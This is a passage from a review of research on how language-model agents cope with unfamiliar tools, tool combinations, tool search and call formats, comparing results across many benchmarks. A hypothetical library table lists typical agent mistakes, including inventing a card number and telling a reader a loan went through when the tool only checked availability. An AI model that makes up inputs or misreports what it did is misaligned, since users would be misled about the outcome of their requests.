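|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 95 | 85 | 82 | 80 |
| *0.99ⁿ* | *95* | *90* | *86* | *82* | *78* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 83 | 80 | 71 | 60 |
| *0.98ⁿ* | *90* | *82* | *74* | *67* | *60* |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 83 | 70 | 53 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 83 | 83 | 60 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models' performance drops sharply outside familiar task templates, and that depth makes the drop worse. For Claude Opus 4.6, compounding alone is enough to explain the decline. Its results stay close to the 98% row and people's stay close to the 99% row, so a small, constant difference in reliability would produce most of the widening gap between them. The 20-point gap at 25 nodes is also less certain than it looks, because it amounts to six puzzles out of only 30 at that level.

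A constant error rate per node, compounded over more nodes, does not explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. Solving 83% of 15-node puzzles implies about 99% reliability per node, but solving 13% of 25-node puzzles implies only about 92%. It rarely solved these largest puzzles completely, but it still got 74% of their nodes right.

In the recorded runs, agents lost track of the order of steps as the number of nodes grew. At 5 nodes, most models made fewer than 9% of their dependent calls before they had all the results those calls needed. At 20 nodes, the share was 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Agents also used earlier results less reliably. At 5 nodes, most models took the inputs for 77–90% of dependent calls from the results of the right earlier steps. At 20 nodes, the best model did so for 53% of them and the weaker models for less than 20%, so the weaker models were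 mostly guessing or using results from the wrong place.

Some failures seem to come from stopping too early. In the 20-node puzzles, GPT-5 solved 20% of the puzzles and uncovered only 28% of the hidden objects. It made about 120 calls per puzzle, while the more successful GPT-5.4 made 214. Guo and colleagues infer that GPT-5 ended its runs too soon. But it also made about 11 calls per puzzle with a required parameter missing, so it may have been stuck in some runs well before it ended them.

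*AgentEscapeBench* tests more than new tasks with familiar tools. Many of its tools perform standard operations, such as decoding text or searching a file, but the agent may never have seen them in this form, and the room changes as the agent acts. It also lacks a control that presents the same graphs as ordinary office work. If agents did equally well on both versions at 5 nodes but much better on the office version at 25, that would support the claim that unfamiliarity hurts performance more as depth increases. If they did equally badly on both at 25, the length of the puzzles would be the more likely cause of failure.

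## Tools the agent has never seen

An agent receives its list of tools with each request, so it can in principle use a tool that did not exist when its developers trained it. Suppose the library adds one entry to its agent's list:

- `find_audiobook` checks whether a recording is free to borrow. Parameters: `title`, `card_no`.

A reader then asks for *Middlemarch* to listen to on the train.

| What the agent must do | In this case | A typical mistake |
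|---|---|---|
| Read the description | Notice that one tool deals with recordings | Call `check_catalogue`, as for every book in training |
| Infer the function | See that the tool checks a recording but does not borrow it | Tell the reader that the loan has gone through |
| Fill in the parameters | Take the title from the request and ask for the card number | Make up a card number |
| Interpret the output | Read `avail: 0, queue: 4` as "none free, four people waiting" | Report four copies |

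An agent that has memorised that it should call `check_catalogue` for books never tries the new tool. It finds the printed copy at Harbour Street and gets no error message, so it has no signal that it answered the wrong question.

A wrong parameter does produce an error, but an agent may not make good use of the error. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which this happened. The question was how many more letters Lori Lyons's first name has than the first name of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. The agent called `family_relationship_finder` with a parameter, `output_format`, that the tool does not have. After the error it removed the parameter, but it searched for Lyons's relatives instead of Broderip's. It then tried a second, similar tool and invented the same parameter again. When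 it finally queried that tool correctly for Broderip's sibling, the tool had no record of Broderip, and the agent gave up. An agent with different training queried the first tool for Broderip's sibling, got the name Tom Hood, and correctly answered one letter.

### Using a new tool and choosing one

*ToolLLM* introduced its three levels of novelty in 2023. Qin and colleagues collected 16,464 functions in 49 categories from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer functions to other programs. ChatGPT wrote instructions that required using them and searched for solutions, producing 126,486 solved examples. The researchers trained ToolLLaMA, a version of the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA 2, on these examples. The table gives the percentage of single-tool instructions that each model completed.

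| Test | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, familiar tools | 57.0 | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| New tools, familiar category | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| New tools, new category | 62.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 |

ToolLLaMA did slightly better with new tools than with familiar ones. The new tools probably came with easier tasks, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 also scored higher on them, and Qin and colleagues had trained neither model on this data. Comparing ToolLLaMA with ChatGPT roughly corrects for difficulty. ToolLLaMA was 2.5 points ahead of ChatGPT on familiar tools, 4 points behind on new tools in a familiar category, and 1.5 points ahead in new categories. If distance from the training data had mattered much, ToolLLaMA should have done worst relative to ChatGPT in the new categories.

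The test made the tasks easier in two ways. Each agent could go back and try another approach when one failed. Without that option, ToolLLaMA completed only 25–33% of the tasks, though it still did no worse with new tools. More importantly, the researchers gave each agent the right functions for its task, so it never had to find them in a long list.

The same paper also tests ToolLLaMA on APIBench, a dataset of requests for machine-learning models in which the agent must write the call that loads a suitable one. When the prompt contained the documentation of the correct function, ToolLLaMA wrote 86–89% of the calls correctly across three collections, compared with 89–94% for a model trained on APIBench itself. When a search program chose the documentation instead, ToolLLaMA's accuracy fell to 17%, 51% and 41%. Much of that loss is due to the search program, but the results suggest that an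 agent can use an unfamiliar function fairly well when given the right documentation.

*GenTool* (He et al.) tested whether models could choose the right tool. Each model received a question, five tools with similar descriptions, and the option of answering without a tool. ToolLLaMA produced a valid call 99.4% of the time but chose correctly only 17.7% of the time, about the same as the 16.7% expected from guessing at random among the six options.

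He and colleagues suggest that ToolLLaMA probably scored low because its training data differs from their dataset. ToolLLaMA's age may also matter. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a newer model of about the same size, chose correctly 40.5% of the time without further training, and GPT-4o did so 75.9% of the time.

In *GenTool*, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write weaker versions of existing tools to teach models to choose between tools. For a question about the best restaurants in New York and their cuisines, a weak tool might list ten restaurants without the cuisines. Some pairs of training examples show a question first without a suitable tool and then with one, while others show it first with only the weak tool and then with the stronger one added. After this training, LLaMA 3.1 8B chose the right tool 90.2% of the time overall. The table breaks this result down by *GenTool*'s four cases.

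| | Tool seen in training | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Question seen in training** | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| **New question** | 91.6% | 80.6% |

Accuracy is 11 points lower with a new tool than with a familiar one when the question is also new, but not when the question is familiar. The four conditions use different questions and different kinds of choice, so the pattern is only suggestive.

In the same paper, when He and colleagues trained LLaMA 3.1 8B only on examples closely related to the test, its accuracy fell from 40.5% to 17.1%. They conclude that models memorise tools instead of understanding them.

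However, the experiment's design makes this outcome likely. In many of the related training examples the best tool is missing, so the correct response is to use a weaker tool or none. A model that memorises this response will give the wrong answer when the better tool appears in the test. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model ignore the tool descriptions it is given, but not how often ordinary training does this.

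### Trying a tool out

Gao and colleagues' method, ToolMaster, trains agents to try out new tools before using them to solve a task. A larger model first produces example runs in which it calls some tools on sample inputs, notes the results, and then solves the task. The agent imitates these runs and then practises with reinforcement learning. All 2,300 training questions come from *ToolLLM*'s data.

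The agents were also tested on two other sets of tools: TMDB, a film database with more than 50 functions, and ToolHop, which has questions that require several tools in sequence. The scores below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 16.7 |
| Imitating a larger model's successful runs | 65.0 | 27.4 |
| *ToolLLM*'s method | 68.0 | 34.0 |
| FTRL (RL with feedback from the tools) | 56.0 | 29.1 |
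| ToolRL (RL with a reward for correct calls) | 67.0 | 32.5 |
| ToolMaster | 86.0 | 37.4 |

ToolMaster was the only method that helped on both ToolHop and TMDB. The other four helped on ToolHop but left the model worse at using TMDB, a film database, than before training. ToolMaster's advantage is smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which it raised from 79.0% to 82.0% on TMDB and from 38.6% to 45.0% on ToolHop.

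Gao and colleagues also sorted ToolHop's tools by how closely their documentation resembled that of a tool in the training data. They measured this resemblance with a program that turns text into vectors and compares them. One pair with a low similarity score includes a tool that extracts the first letter of a text and a tool that returns a random word with a given beginning. The two descriptions share a subject, but experience with one tool helps little with the other.

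For comparison, the researchers trained a second agent without the trial calls. ToolMaster's calls succeeded more often in all three groups of tools, with the clearest gains on the tools least and most similar to those in training. On 330 questions that required tools from every group, the comparison agent most often called the tools most like those in its training, while ToolMaster called the three groups about equally often. ToolMaster also gained more on questions with at least one unfamiliar tool than on questions with only familiar ones. The gain on the most similar tools suggests that trials also correct some habits the agent has carried over from nearly identical tools.

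Gao and colleagues warn that an agent may change real data when it tries out unknown tools. These trials also use up the agent's limited turns, which might be a reason to train agents to make as few as possible.

*ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against this. The study used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 473 functions. None of the 90 training tasks required the Amazon or Gmail apps. Of the test tasks, 168 used only familiar apps and 417 required at least one of the two held-out apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

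| Model and training | Familiar apps | Held-out apps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, RL on the final result | 70.8 | 61.2 | −9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MatchTIR | 75.6 | 58.3 | −17.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ToolCompass | 78.2 | 70.0 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no added training | 70.2 | 63.1 | −7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no added training | 70.8 | 58.5 | −12.3 |

MatchTIR rewards an agent for calls that match a reference solution. Compared with ordinary RL, it improved results with familiar apps and worsened them with new ones. The four-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern. On the new apps, the MatchTIR agent made an average of 21 calls per task, compared with 32 for the ordinary RL agent. But it also did less useful exploration, with 4.2 useful trials compared with 10.5.

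The last two rows serve as a control. Fang and colleagues did not train GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 on the 90 tasks, so the split between familiar and held-out apps does not apply to these models, yet both did worse on the held-out group. The Amazon and Gmail tasks are therefore probably harder in themselves, and most of the 9.7-point drop under ordinary RL may not come from unfamiliar tools. MatchTIR's drop is large enough to be better evidence of a training effect.

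ToolCompass tries to direct the trials rather than reduce their number. Fang and colleagues noticed that after ordinary RL, the model's internal states for calls to the same app were close together, even when the calls did different things. The states for similar calls to different apps, such as searching for a product on Amazon and a song on Spotify, were far apart. So they gave each training tool a function label, such as "search or list items" or "delete", and added a term to the training objective that groups calls by function.

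A small added network converts the model's internal state at the end of a call into a vector z of length one. Each function k has a prototype μₖ, which is a running average of the vectors for its calls, scaled to length one. The probability that a call belongs to function k is

p(k | z) = exp(μₖ·z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ·z / τ).

The product μₖ·z is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions, and τ controls how sharply the probability responds to it. Training minimises the average of −log p for the correct function, which pulls each call towards its function's prototype. A second term pushes the average direction of each function's calls away from the other functions' prototypes. Developers discard the network and the prototypes after training, so the finished agent runs at its usual speed.

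On held-out apps, the ToolCompass agent made 12.6 useful trials and 4.1 unproductive ones per task, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for ordinary RL. This is consistent with the agent recognising what an unfamiliar tool is for. But the split holds out apps rather than kinds of function, and most of what Amazon and Gmail offer has a counterpart in some training app. An agent that met a new kind of function would have no prototype to help it.

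Fang and colleagues ran the same comparison on a second benchmark, FTRL, with five subjects held out, including music and zoology. Almost every model scored higher on the held-out tools. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 54.3 on them and 33.1 on the familiar tools. The held-out part has only 32 questions, and they are evidently easier, so the higher scores don't show that new tools improve performance.

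### Tools with no meaningful names

In all these tests, an unfamiliar tool still has a name such as `search_songs`. The model has read millions of similar names in pretraining, so it can guess what the tool does. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes this help. It simulates a computer system with 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and testing network connections, and replaces the tools' names with codes such as `fn_3d8a`. It also replaces the names of parameters and output fields, and the words for success and failure. The agent gets no descriptions, and it learns which parameters a tool takes only by calling it wrongly and reading the error.

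Each run has five tasks, so an agent can reuse what it has learned. Toh and colleagues ran 15 models 20 times each. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent completed all five tasks.

| | Normal names | Scrambled | Scrambled, with names that change | All complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 25 |
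| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the nine models behind this average, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed every run with scrambled names, and the other six completed none. All nine had done well with normal names except the small GPT-OSS 20B, which scored 60%. A good score with familiar names is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out a tool's function from its behaviour.

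The scrambling removes names and descriptions together, so it cannot measure how much a name alone helps. The tests in Lv and colleagues' OpenAgent sandbox that only rename tools come closer to measuring this. Few real tools are as opaque as `fn_3d8a`, and Toh and colleagues call their setting a worst case.

In the third column, some of the tools also swap codes in a cycle between tasks. Suppose the code that used to read files now lists folders. The folder tool's old code must now belong to another tool in the cycle, so it is a sensible one to try next. The agents generally did not reason this way. They kept using codes that no longer worked, or tried everything. Letting models reason for longer raised the completion rate, but mostly because they searched for longer.

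The last column also adds random timeouts and a step limit for some tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell to zero under these conditions, partly because the measure is strict. It still solved an average of 2.9 of the five tasks. Across the four models that Toh and colleagues tested with a written memory of what each tool does, the memory raised the completion rate by an average of 9 points with all complications and 8 points with scrambling alone.

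PA-Tool, a 2025 method, renames the tools to suit the model instead of changing the model. The model generates many names for a tool, and PA-Tool picks the one most similar to the others, on the theory that such a name is familiar to the model from pretraining. Only a developer who controls the tool list can use this method.

### More kinds of tool or more examples

A developer can also prepare an agent for new tools by training it on a wider variety of tools. Chen and colleagues compared this with adding more training runs. In one series, they kept the training set at 12,000 runs and drew the tools from one, two, three and then four domains, which increased the number of tools from 174 to 373. In the other, they used Gen-DR's search-and-browse questions and increased the number of runs from 12,000 to 48,000. The table gives success rates in per cent.

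| Benchmark | Before training | 12,000 runs, finance | 12,000 runs, four domains | 12,000 runs, search only | 48,000 runs, search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xbench-DeepSearch | 24.0 | 31.2 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| GAIA | 22.4 | 32.0 | 50.5 | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| FinSearchComp (T3) | 7.1 | 19.0 | 29.8 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| MedAgentBench | 38.4 | 38.8 | 47.6 | 22.9 | 29.7 |
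| SWE-bench Verified | 10.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Toolathlon | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a quarter of the data, the four-domain agent beats the search-only agent on six of these benchmarks and ties on xbench-DeepSearch. The tie also supports training on varied domains, because search-only training targets this kind of task.

The largest gaps are partly due to search-only training, which lowered the model's scores below their level before training. Narrow training can therefore be worse than none for an agent that will meet specialised tools. On MedAgentBench, the four-domain agent leads by 18 points. About half of that lead comes from varied training improving the model, and the rest from search-only training lowering its score from 38.4% to 29.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, varied training added only 1.7 points, while search-only training removed 6.6.

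Variety does not always explain the improvement, either. Chen and colleagues also trained an agent on 12,000 runs with only medical tools, and it scored 47.1% on MedAgentBench, almost the same as the four-domain agent. The score in the series above started low because the first domain was finance. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent trained only on academic tools scored 14.2%, higher than the four-domain agent.

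Variety does help on average. Chen and colleagues sort the benchmarks into six groups and average across the groups. The single-domain agents score between 20.2% and 22.6%, and the four-domain agent's results average 26.4%. A single well-chosen domain can be enough for one benchmark, but a developer who doesn't know which tools will come next is better off with several. More domains also bring more combinations of tools, whose effect is a separate question.

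The evidence that more varied data helps is stronger than the evidence that more data doesn't. Every agent in this comparison trained for 300 steps, and the paper gives a batch size of 64. If each item in a batch is one recorded run, training covered 300 × 64 = 19,200 runs, so the agent with 48,000 runs available would have trained on fewer than half of them. Chen and colleagues may have packed several runs into each item, which would remove the problem. Otherwise, the flat results for search-only data are partly due to stopping training early.

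### New tools with the usual call format

The Finance Agent Benchmark comes closer than Chen and colleagues' other benchmarks to isolating the effect of new tools. Its questions are also new, but its protocol and stateless environment match the training data.

The benchmark Chen and colleagues ran is probably the one from the evaluation company Vals AI, because it matches the name they use and the four tools they list (EDGAR search, web search, a page parser and a retrieval tool). However, they cite a paper by Choi and others on a different benchmark, FinAgentBench, a dataset for finding the right documents in financial question answering.

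Qwen3-8B answered 2% of the questions before training, 28% after SFT on the full *DIVE* data and 34% after RL. The last score equals that of GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model whose runs Qwen3-8B had imitated. Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, both from 2025, tied for the highest score in the comparison, at 39%.

The single-domain results suggest that the gain did not come from learning about finance, even though finance supplies almost half of the training tools. After SFT on 12,000 runs, the agent trained on financial tools scored 14% on questions about company filings, the one trained on medical tools 12%, and the one trained on academic tools 10%. After RL, the financial agent scored 22% and the medical agent 16%. All the scores in this set of results are even numbers, which is consistent with a 50-question test. On a test of that size, the financial agent's lead over the medical agent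 would be one question after SFT and three after RL.

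## Familiar tools in new combinations

An agent may have trained with every tool it is given and still use them badly together. The library agent trained with `bus_times` and with `check_catalogue`, but never in the same task. When a task offers both, the agent has to work out for itself that a branch on a direct bus route may suit a reader better than the nearest one.

| Change to the set | In the library | Likely mistake |
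|---|---|---|
| More distractors | Forty tools for fines, printing and room bookings join the original three | Call one that merely sounds relevant |
| A near-duplicate | `search_catalogue` lists the books a branch owns, including those on loan | Report a borrowed copy as available |
| A missing favourite | `check_catalogue` is gone, but `due_dates` shows which copies are out | Call the missing tool anyway, or give up |
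| A longer prompt | Tool descriptions fill a hundred pages | Overlook a detail of the request |
| A new order | `find_branch` now needs a list of open branches, which `opening_hours` supplies | Start with `find_branch` out of habit |
| A shortcut | `where_to_borrow` finds the nearest open branch with the book in one call | Take the old three steps |

### Distractors, shortcuts and reversed steps

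Distractors are tools that an agent should not call. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), a study of how agents choose tools, uses a registry of 100 invented tools with several kinds of distractor. One tool creates a calendar event, which is wrong when the task is to change an existing event. `search_emails` and `search_email_ids` are easy to confuse, and `delete_file` does damage if the agent calls it by mistake. Other distractors come from unrelated fields such as payments or security. `update_event` may be the right tool for a task, but it is useless until the agent knows the event's identifier. It is a distractor at the first step and the correct choice later, so a tester cannot label each tool useful or useless for the whole task.

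Lv and colleagues tested shortcuts and reversed steps in their OpenAgent sandbox. For the shortcut, they added a tool that replaces a chain of calls from training. The RL agent used this tool more readily than the SFT agent and finished its tasks with fewer calls.

Both agents did much worse when the test reversed the tool order, requiring tool B before tool A where training had required A before B. The documentation stated the new order, but both agents often followed the old one. The model trained with 800 steps of SFT scored 28.0 points below the baseline without changes, compared with 8.5 points below for the model without SFT. This difference may be partly because the model without SFT had less accuracy to lose. When the researchers also trained on runs with reworded tool names and descriptions, the drop shrank to 10.6 points. The rewording did not change the tool order, so the model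 probably benefited by learning to read the descriptions.

These two tests changed more than the combination of tools. The shortcut tool was new and the reversed tools had new requirements, so in *DIVE*'s terms the pool arguably shifted too.

### What counts as a new toolset

The number of ways to choose 20 tools from *DIVE*'s pool of 373 is 373! / (20! × 353!), or about 7 × 10³². The training data contain 46,398 toolsets. The chance that 20 tools drawn at random would match one of those toolsets is less than one in 10²⁸.

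Chen and colleagues drew tool sets less freely because each set had to suit the task's subject, but even the 61 biology tools can form about 6 × 10¹⁵ different sets of 20.

New sets can also be very similar to old ones. Two random sets of 26 tools drawn from the 50 academic tools share 13.5 tools on average (26 × 26 / 50). Counting each set as different therefore overstates how much practice the agent gets in choosing between unfamiliar alternatives.

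DIVE-Eval's toolsets are also new, but they carry no toolset label because the label makes sense only for sets unlike those the sampling procedure produces. GAIA's set gets the label because it has only two tools, search and browse. The agent may well have used the two together before, because one of the finance tasks offers both among its 28 tools.

Under this reading, "out-of-distribution" mostly means a shorter list of tools. Eight of Chen and colleagues' nine out-of-distribution benchmarks offer two to four tools, while the agent learned to choose from 15 to 50. These results therefore reveal little about how an agent copes with more distractors. Only Toolathlon selects a separate set of tools for each task from a large pool.

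The other benchmarks give every task the same tools, so they cannot measure how much an agent's score would vary with a different set. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests software repair on 500 tasks, but all of them use one toolset. An agent trained on a fixed set can also learn a routine for those tools without ever reading the tool list, and that routine will work only until the list changes.

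### More toolsets from the same tools

Chen and colleagues tested whether new combinations are enough or whether an agent also needs new tools. They started with 12,000 training runs on finance tasks and expanded to 48,000 in two ways. One series drew more toolsets from the same pool of 174 tools. The other also expanded the pool to 373 by adding tools from medicine, biology and academic literature. The number of different toolsets grew about equally in both. The table shows success rates in per cent after SFT.

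| Benchmark | 12,000 runs, finance pool | 48,000 runs, finance pool | 48,000 runs, growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinSearchComp (T2) | 57.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| FinSearchComp (T3) | 19.0 | 25.3 | 33.3 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 14.0 | 16.5 | 27.0 |
| MedAgentBench | 38.8 | 42.0 | 50.2 |
| GAIA | 32.0 | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 31.2 | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| BrowseComp | 6.5 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
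| HLE | 8.5 | 11.0 | 13.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10.9 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Toolathlon | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Across the ten rows, the average gain was 5.1 points with the fixed pool and 9.9 points with the growing one. The gains from the fixed pool shrank quickly. The first 12,000 extra runs added an average of 3.1 points, the next 12,000 added 1.3, and the last 12,000 added 0.7.

On MedAgentBench, the growing pool's advantage again seems to come from the medical tools. Every agent whose pool included them scored at least 48.3%. Agents with finance tools plus biology tools, academic tools or both scored between 41.8% and 43.3%, about the same as the agent with 48,000 finance runs. On the Finance Agent Benchmark, adding biology or academic tools at first coincided with lower scores. With 24,000 runs, those agents scored 10% and 12%, compared with 15% for finance alone, a gap of only two or three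 questions on a test of about 50.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of new combinations, because the agents that saw more toolsets also trained on more runs. A cleaner comparison would train two agents on 48,000 finance runs each, one with a few fixed toolsets and one with a new toolset for almost every run.

The results do help with a doubt raised in the previous section, that 300 training steps might have covered only 19,200 runs. If so, the agents given 24,000 and 48,000 finance runs would have trained on the same number of runs of the same kind and should have scored about the same. All ten scores were higher with 48,000, so Chen and colleagues more likely packed several runs into each training item.

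### One set of tools for every task

Most benchmarks give an agent only the tools that suit their tasks, which strongly hints at what to do. Li and colleagues removed this hint in General AgentBench. They took 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks in web search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Ten models each attempted every task twice, once with only the tools for that kind of task and once with the tools for all kinds. The table shows the scores of two models.

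| Benchmark | GPT-5, own tools | GPT-5, all tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5, own tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 45.0 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| WebVoyager | 76.4 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 56.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40.0 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 48.8 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| MathHay | 64.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Tau2-Bench | 60.0 | 32.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
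| MCP-Bench | 95.9 | 59.1 | 96.1 | 72.9 |

Li and colleagues report that all ten models averaged lower with the shared set, by between 7% and 31% of their original score. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9 to 47.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.4 to 45.0. But Claude's seven scores with the shared set average 48.0, not 45.0, so its overall loss may be close to zero.

Claude's gains on the two search benchmarks show that extra tools can help. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes used a tool meant for other tasks. One agent had to identify a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. With web search alone, it refined its query over six turns and found only a superficial description. With the shared set of tools, it searched the site's own catalogue and retrieved the full record. Using another task's tool in this way is sensible, but it means BrowseComp with all tools measures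 a slightly different skill from BrowseComp with search alone.

Distractors may not be the only cause of the losses, because Li and colleagues also replaced each benchmark's instructions with a single common set in the shared setting. This change could matter a good deal on Tau2-Bench, a test of handling customer-service requests, where GPT-5 lost almost half its score.

### Searching for tools

Listing every tool in the prompt takes more tokens as the pool grows. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated office, shopping and finance software with more than 300 tools. The tool descriptions took up about 30,000 tokens, while the model's own text and the tools' results together averaged less than 3,000. A model receives the whole history again at each step, so a run with 11 tool calls sends the list 12 times, or about 360,000 tokens in total. *The 99% Success Paradox*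 (2026) cites an Anthropic example in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up 55,000 tokens, nearly ten times as many per tool as in *ComplexMCP*.

The best model in *ComplexMCP*, Gemini-3-Flash, completed 55% of the 47 tasks. Human volunteers with the same tools and documentation completed 94%. The long list of tools is only one possible reason for the gap, because the tasks also involved many dependent steps and tools that sometimes failed.

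The usual alternative is a search program that shows the agent a shortlist of tools. A longer shortlist is more likely to include a useful tool, partly by chance. If 4 of 58 tools are useful, a random selection of 20 will include at least one of them 83% of the time, so a search program that does so 90% of the time with lists of that length is only slightly better than chance.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) uses a correction for chance to decide how many tools to list for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from these lists, which were usually short, and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. When the right tool was listed but not first, it picked correctly 76.8% and 60.9% of the time, respectively. Even a few distractors can therefore reduce accuracy. On ToolBench, the benchmark from *ToolLLM*, the method's lists contained the right tool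 less often than lists of five did, for 61.9% of requests compared with 64.7%.

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepAgent*, measured how much an agent's success rate falls when it has to find its own tools. Their agent, also called DeepAgent, writes a search query whenever it needs a tool, and a program returns the tools whose documentation is most similar to the query. The table compares success rates when the researchers supplied the right tools and when the agent had to search. GPT-4o used the ReAct method.

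| Benchmark | DeepAgent, tools supplied | DeepAgent, search | GPT-4o, tools supplied | GPT-4o, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 69.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 41.0 |
| API-Bank | 75.3 | 24.0 | 79.2 | 18.0 |
| TMDB | 89.0 | 55.0 | 77.0 | 35.0 |
| Spotify | 75.4 | 50.9 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| ToolHop | 51.3 | 40.6 | 40.0 | 24.1 |

The losses on ToolBench were probably small because it has thousands of overlapping tools, so an agent can often find a substitute. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, improved there from 41% to 55% when it had to search. Its score for following the reference sequence of tools fell from 64.7 to 20.8, so it evidently succeeded with different tools. An agent that misses the right tool is less likely to succeed when the pool has few substitutes, which may be why both agents' scores fell so much on API-Bank.

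An agent that searches for tools can fail to find the right one, or find it and not choose it. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, measured these failures separately on a collection of 16,000 tools. The agent could search up to eight times, saw five tool descriptions per search, and then named the tools it would use without calling them. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B's searches turned up 72% of the tools it needed, but it named only 11% of them. RL mainly improved the model's choice of tools. After RL, its searches turned up slightly fewer of the needed tools, 68%, but it named 51%.

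This skill carried over to AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. When Qwen2.5-7B selected the tools and GPT-5-mini used them, the pair completed 13% of tasks before Qwen's training and 33% after.

Larger models also struggled to name exactly the right combination of tools. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, naming it for 39% of requests, and GPT-5.5 did so for 34%. These figures probably understate how often the chosen tools would do the job, because some tools in this collection can substitute for others. Requests that need several tools were harder than those that need one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.68 on new requests for a single tool and 0.32 on the hardest requests for several, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary tools.

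Dai and colleagues also restricted some training searches to one category, such as sports or finance, to give the model practice with similar tools. This made the task harder for an untrained Qwen3-4B, but it seems to have made the right tools harder to find more than harder to recognise among similar ones. The model's searches found 34% of the needed tools when restricted to a category and 52% when they covered the whole collection. In both cases, it chose a little over 80% of the needed tools it found.

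The search program can also favour tools that agents have used before. In *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval*, Chakraborty (2026) studied the effect of adding agents' shared records of past requests to the searchable tool descriptions. On StableToolBench, a version of the ToolBench collection, the rate at which the right tool reached the top five rose from 66% to 80% for tools with shared records, but fell from 73% to 40% for tools that no agent had used yet. One Shopify tool dropped out of the top five even though it matched the request well.

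Scoring the documentation and the past requests separately avoided this loss, and unused tools reached the top five for 78.5% of requests. An agent's experience with a tool doesn't help if the search program never shows the agent that tool, so a test that includes tool search measures the search program as well as the agent.

*C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), also known as ToolGym, gives the agent only a search tool at the start. The agent has to find any other tools it needs among 5,571 tools from 276 servers. The 50 tasks describe what the user wants without naming tools, as in "send the summary to the team", so that matching keywords is not enough.

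All nine models succeeded on between 85% and 93% of their tool calls, but their answers were much weaker. Gemini 3 Pro's were the most complete, averaging 4.75 out of 10, and the models met the formatting requirements between 3% and 68% of the time. Xi and colleagues conclude that following constraints is a bigger obstacle than calling tools. But a call can succeed even when the agent has chosen the wrong tool. The study also has no comparison in which the agent receives the right tools at the start, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from searching.

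*C-World* provides evidence about how agents respond when a tool they prefer is missing, because Xi and colleagues deliberately made some tools unavailable during a task. In one run, a flight-search tool returned a "not found" error, and the agent switched to a similar tool on another server. After failures of this kind, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried a different approach 84% of the time and GPT-4o-mini did so 37% of the time.

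## Different ways of calling the same tool

An agent can choose the right tool and arguments and still get nothing back, because the software that runs the call accepts only certain formats. For example, an agent looking up patient S1876702's latest HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) for a doctor could write the same call in at least five ways.

| Format | The call | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
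| Structured function call | `{"name": "lab_search", "arguments": {"code": "A1C", "patient": "S1876702"}}` | Writes `patient_id` where the tool expects `patient` |
| Raw HTTP request | `GET /fhir/Observation?code=A1C&patient=S1876702` | Adds a sentence of explanation before `GET` |
| MCP message | `{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "lab_search", "arguments": {"code": "A1C", "patient": "S1876702"}}}` | Puts the arguments directly under `params` |
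| Line of Python | `print(lab_search(code="A1C", patient="S1876702"))` | Leaves out `print`, so the result never appears |
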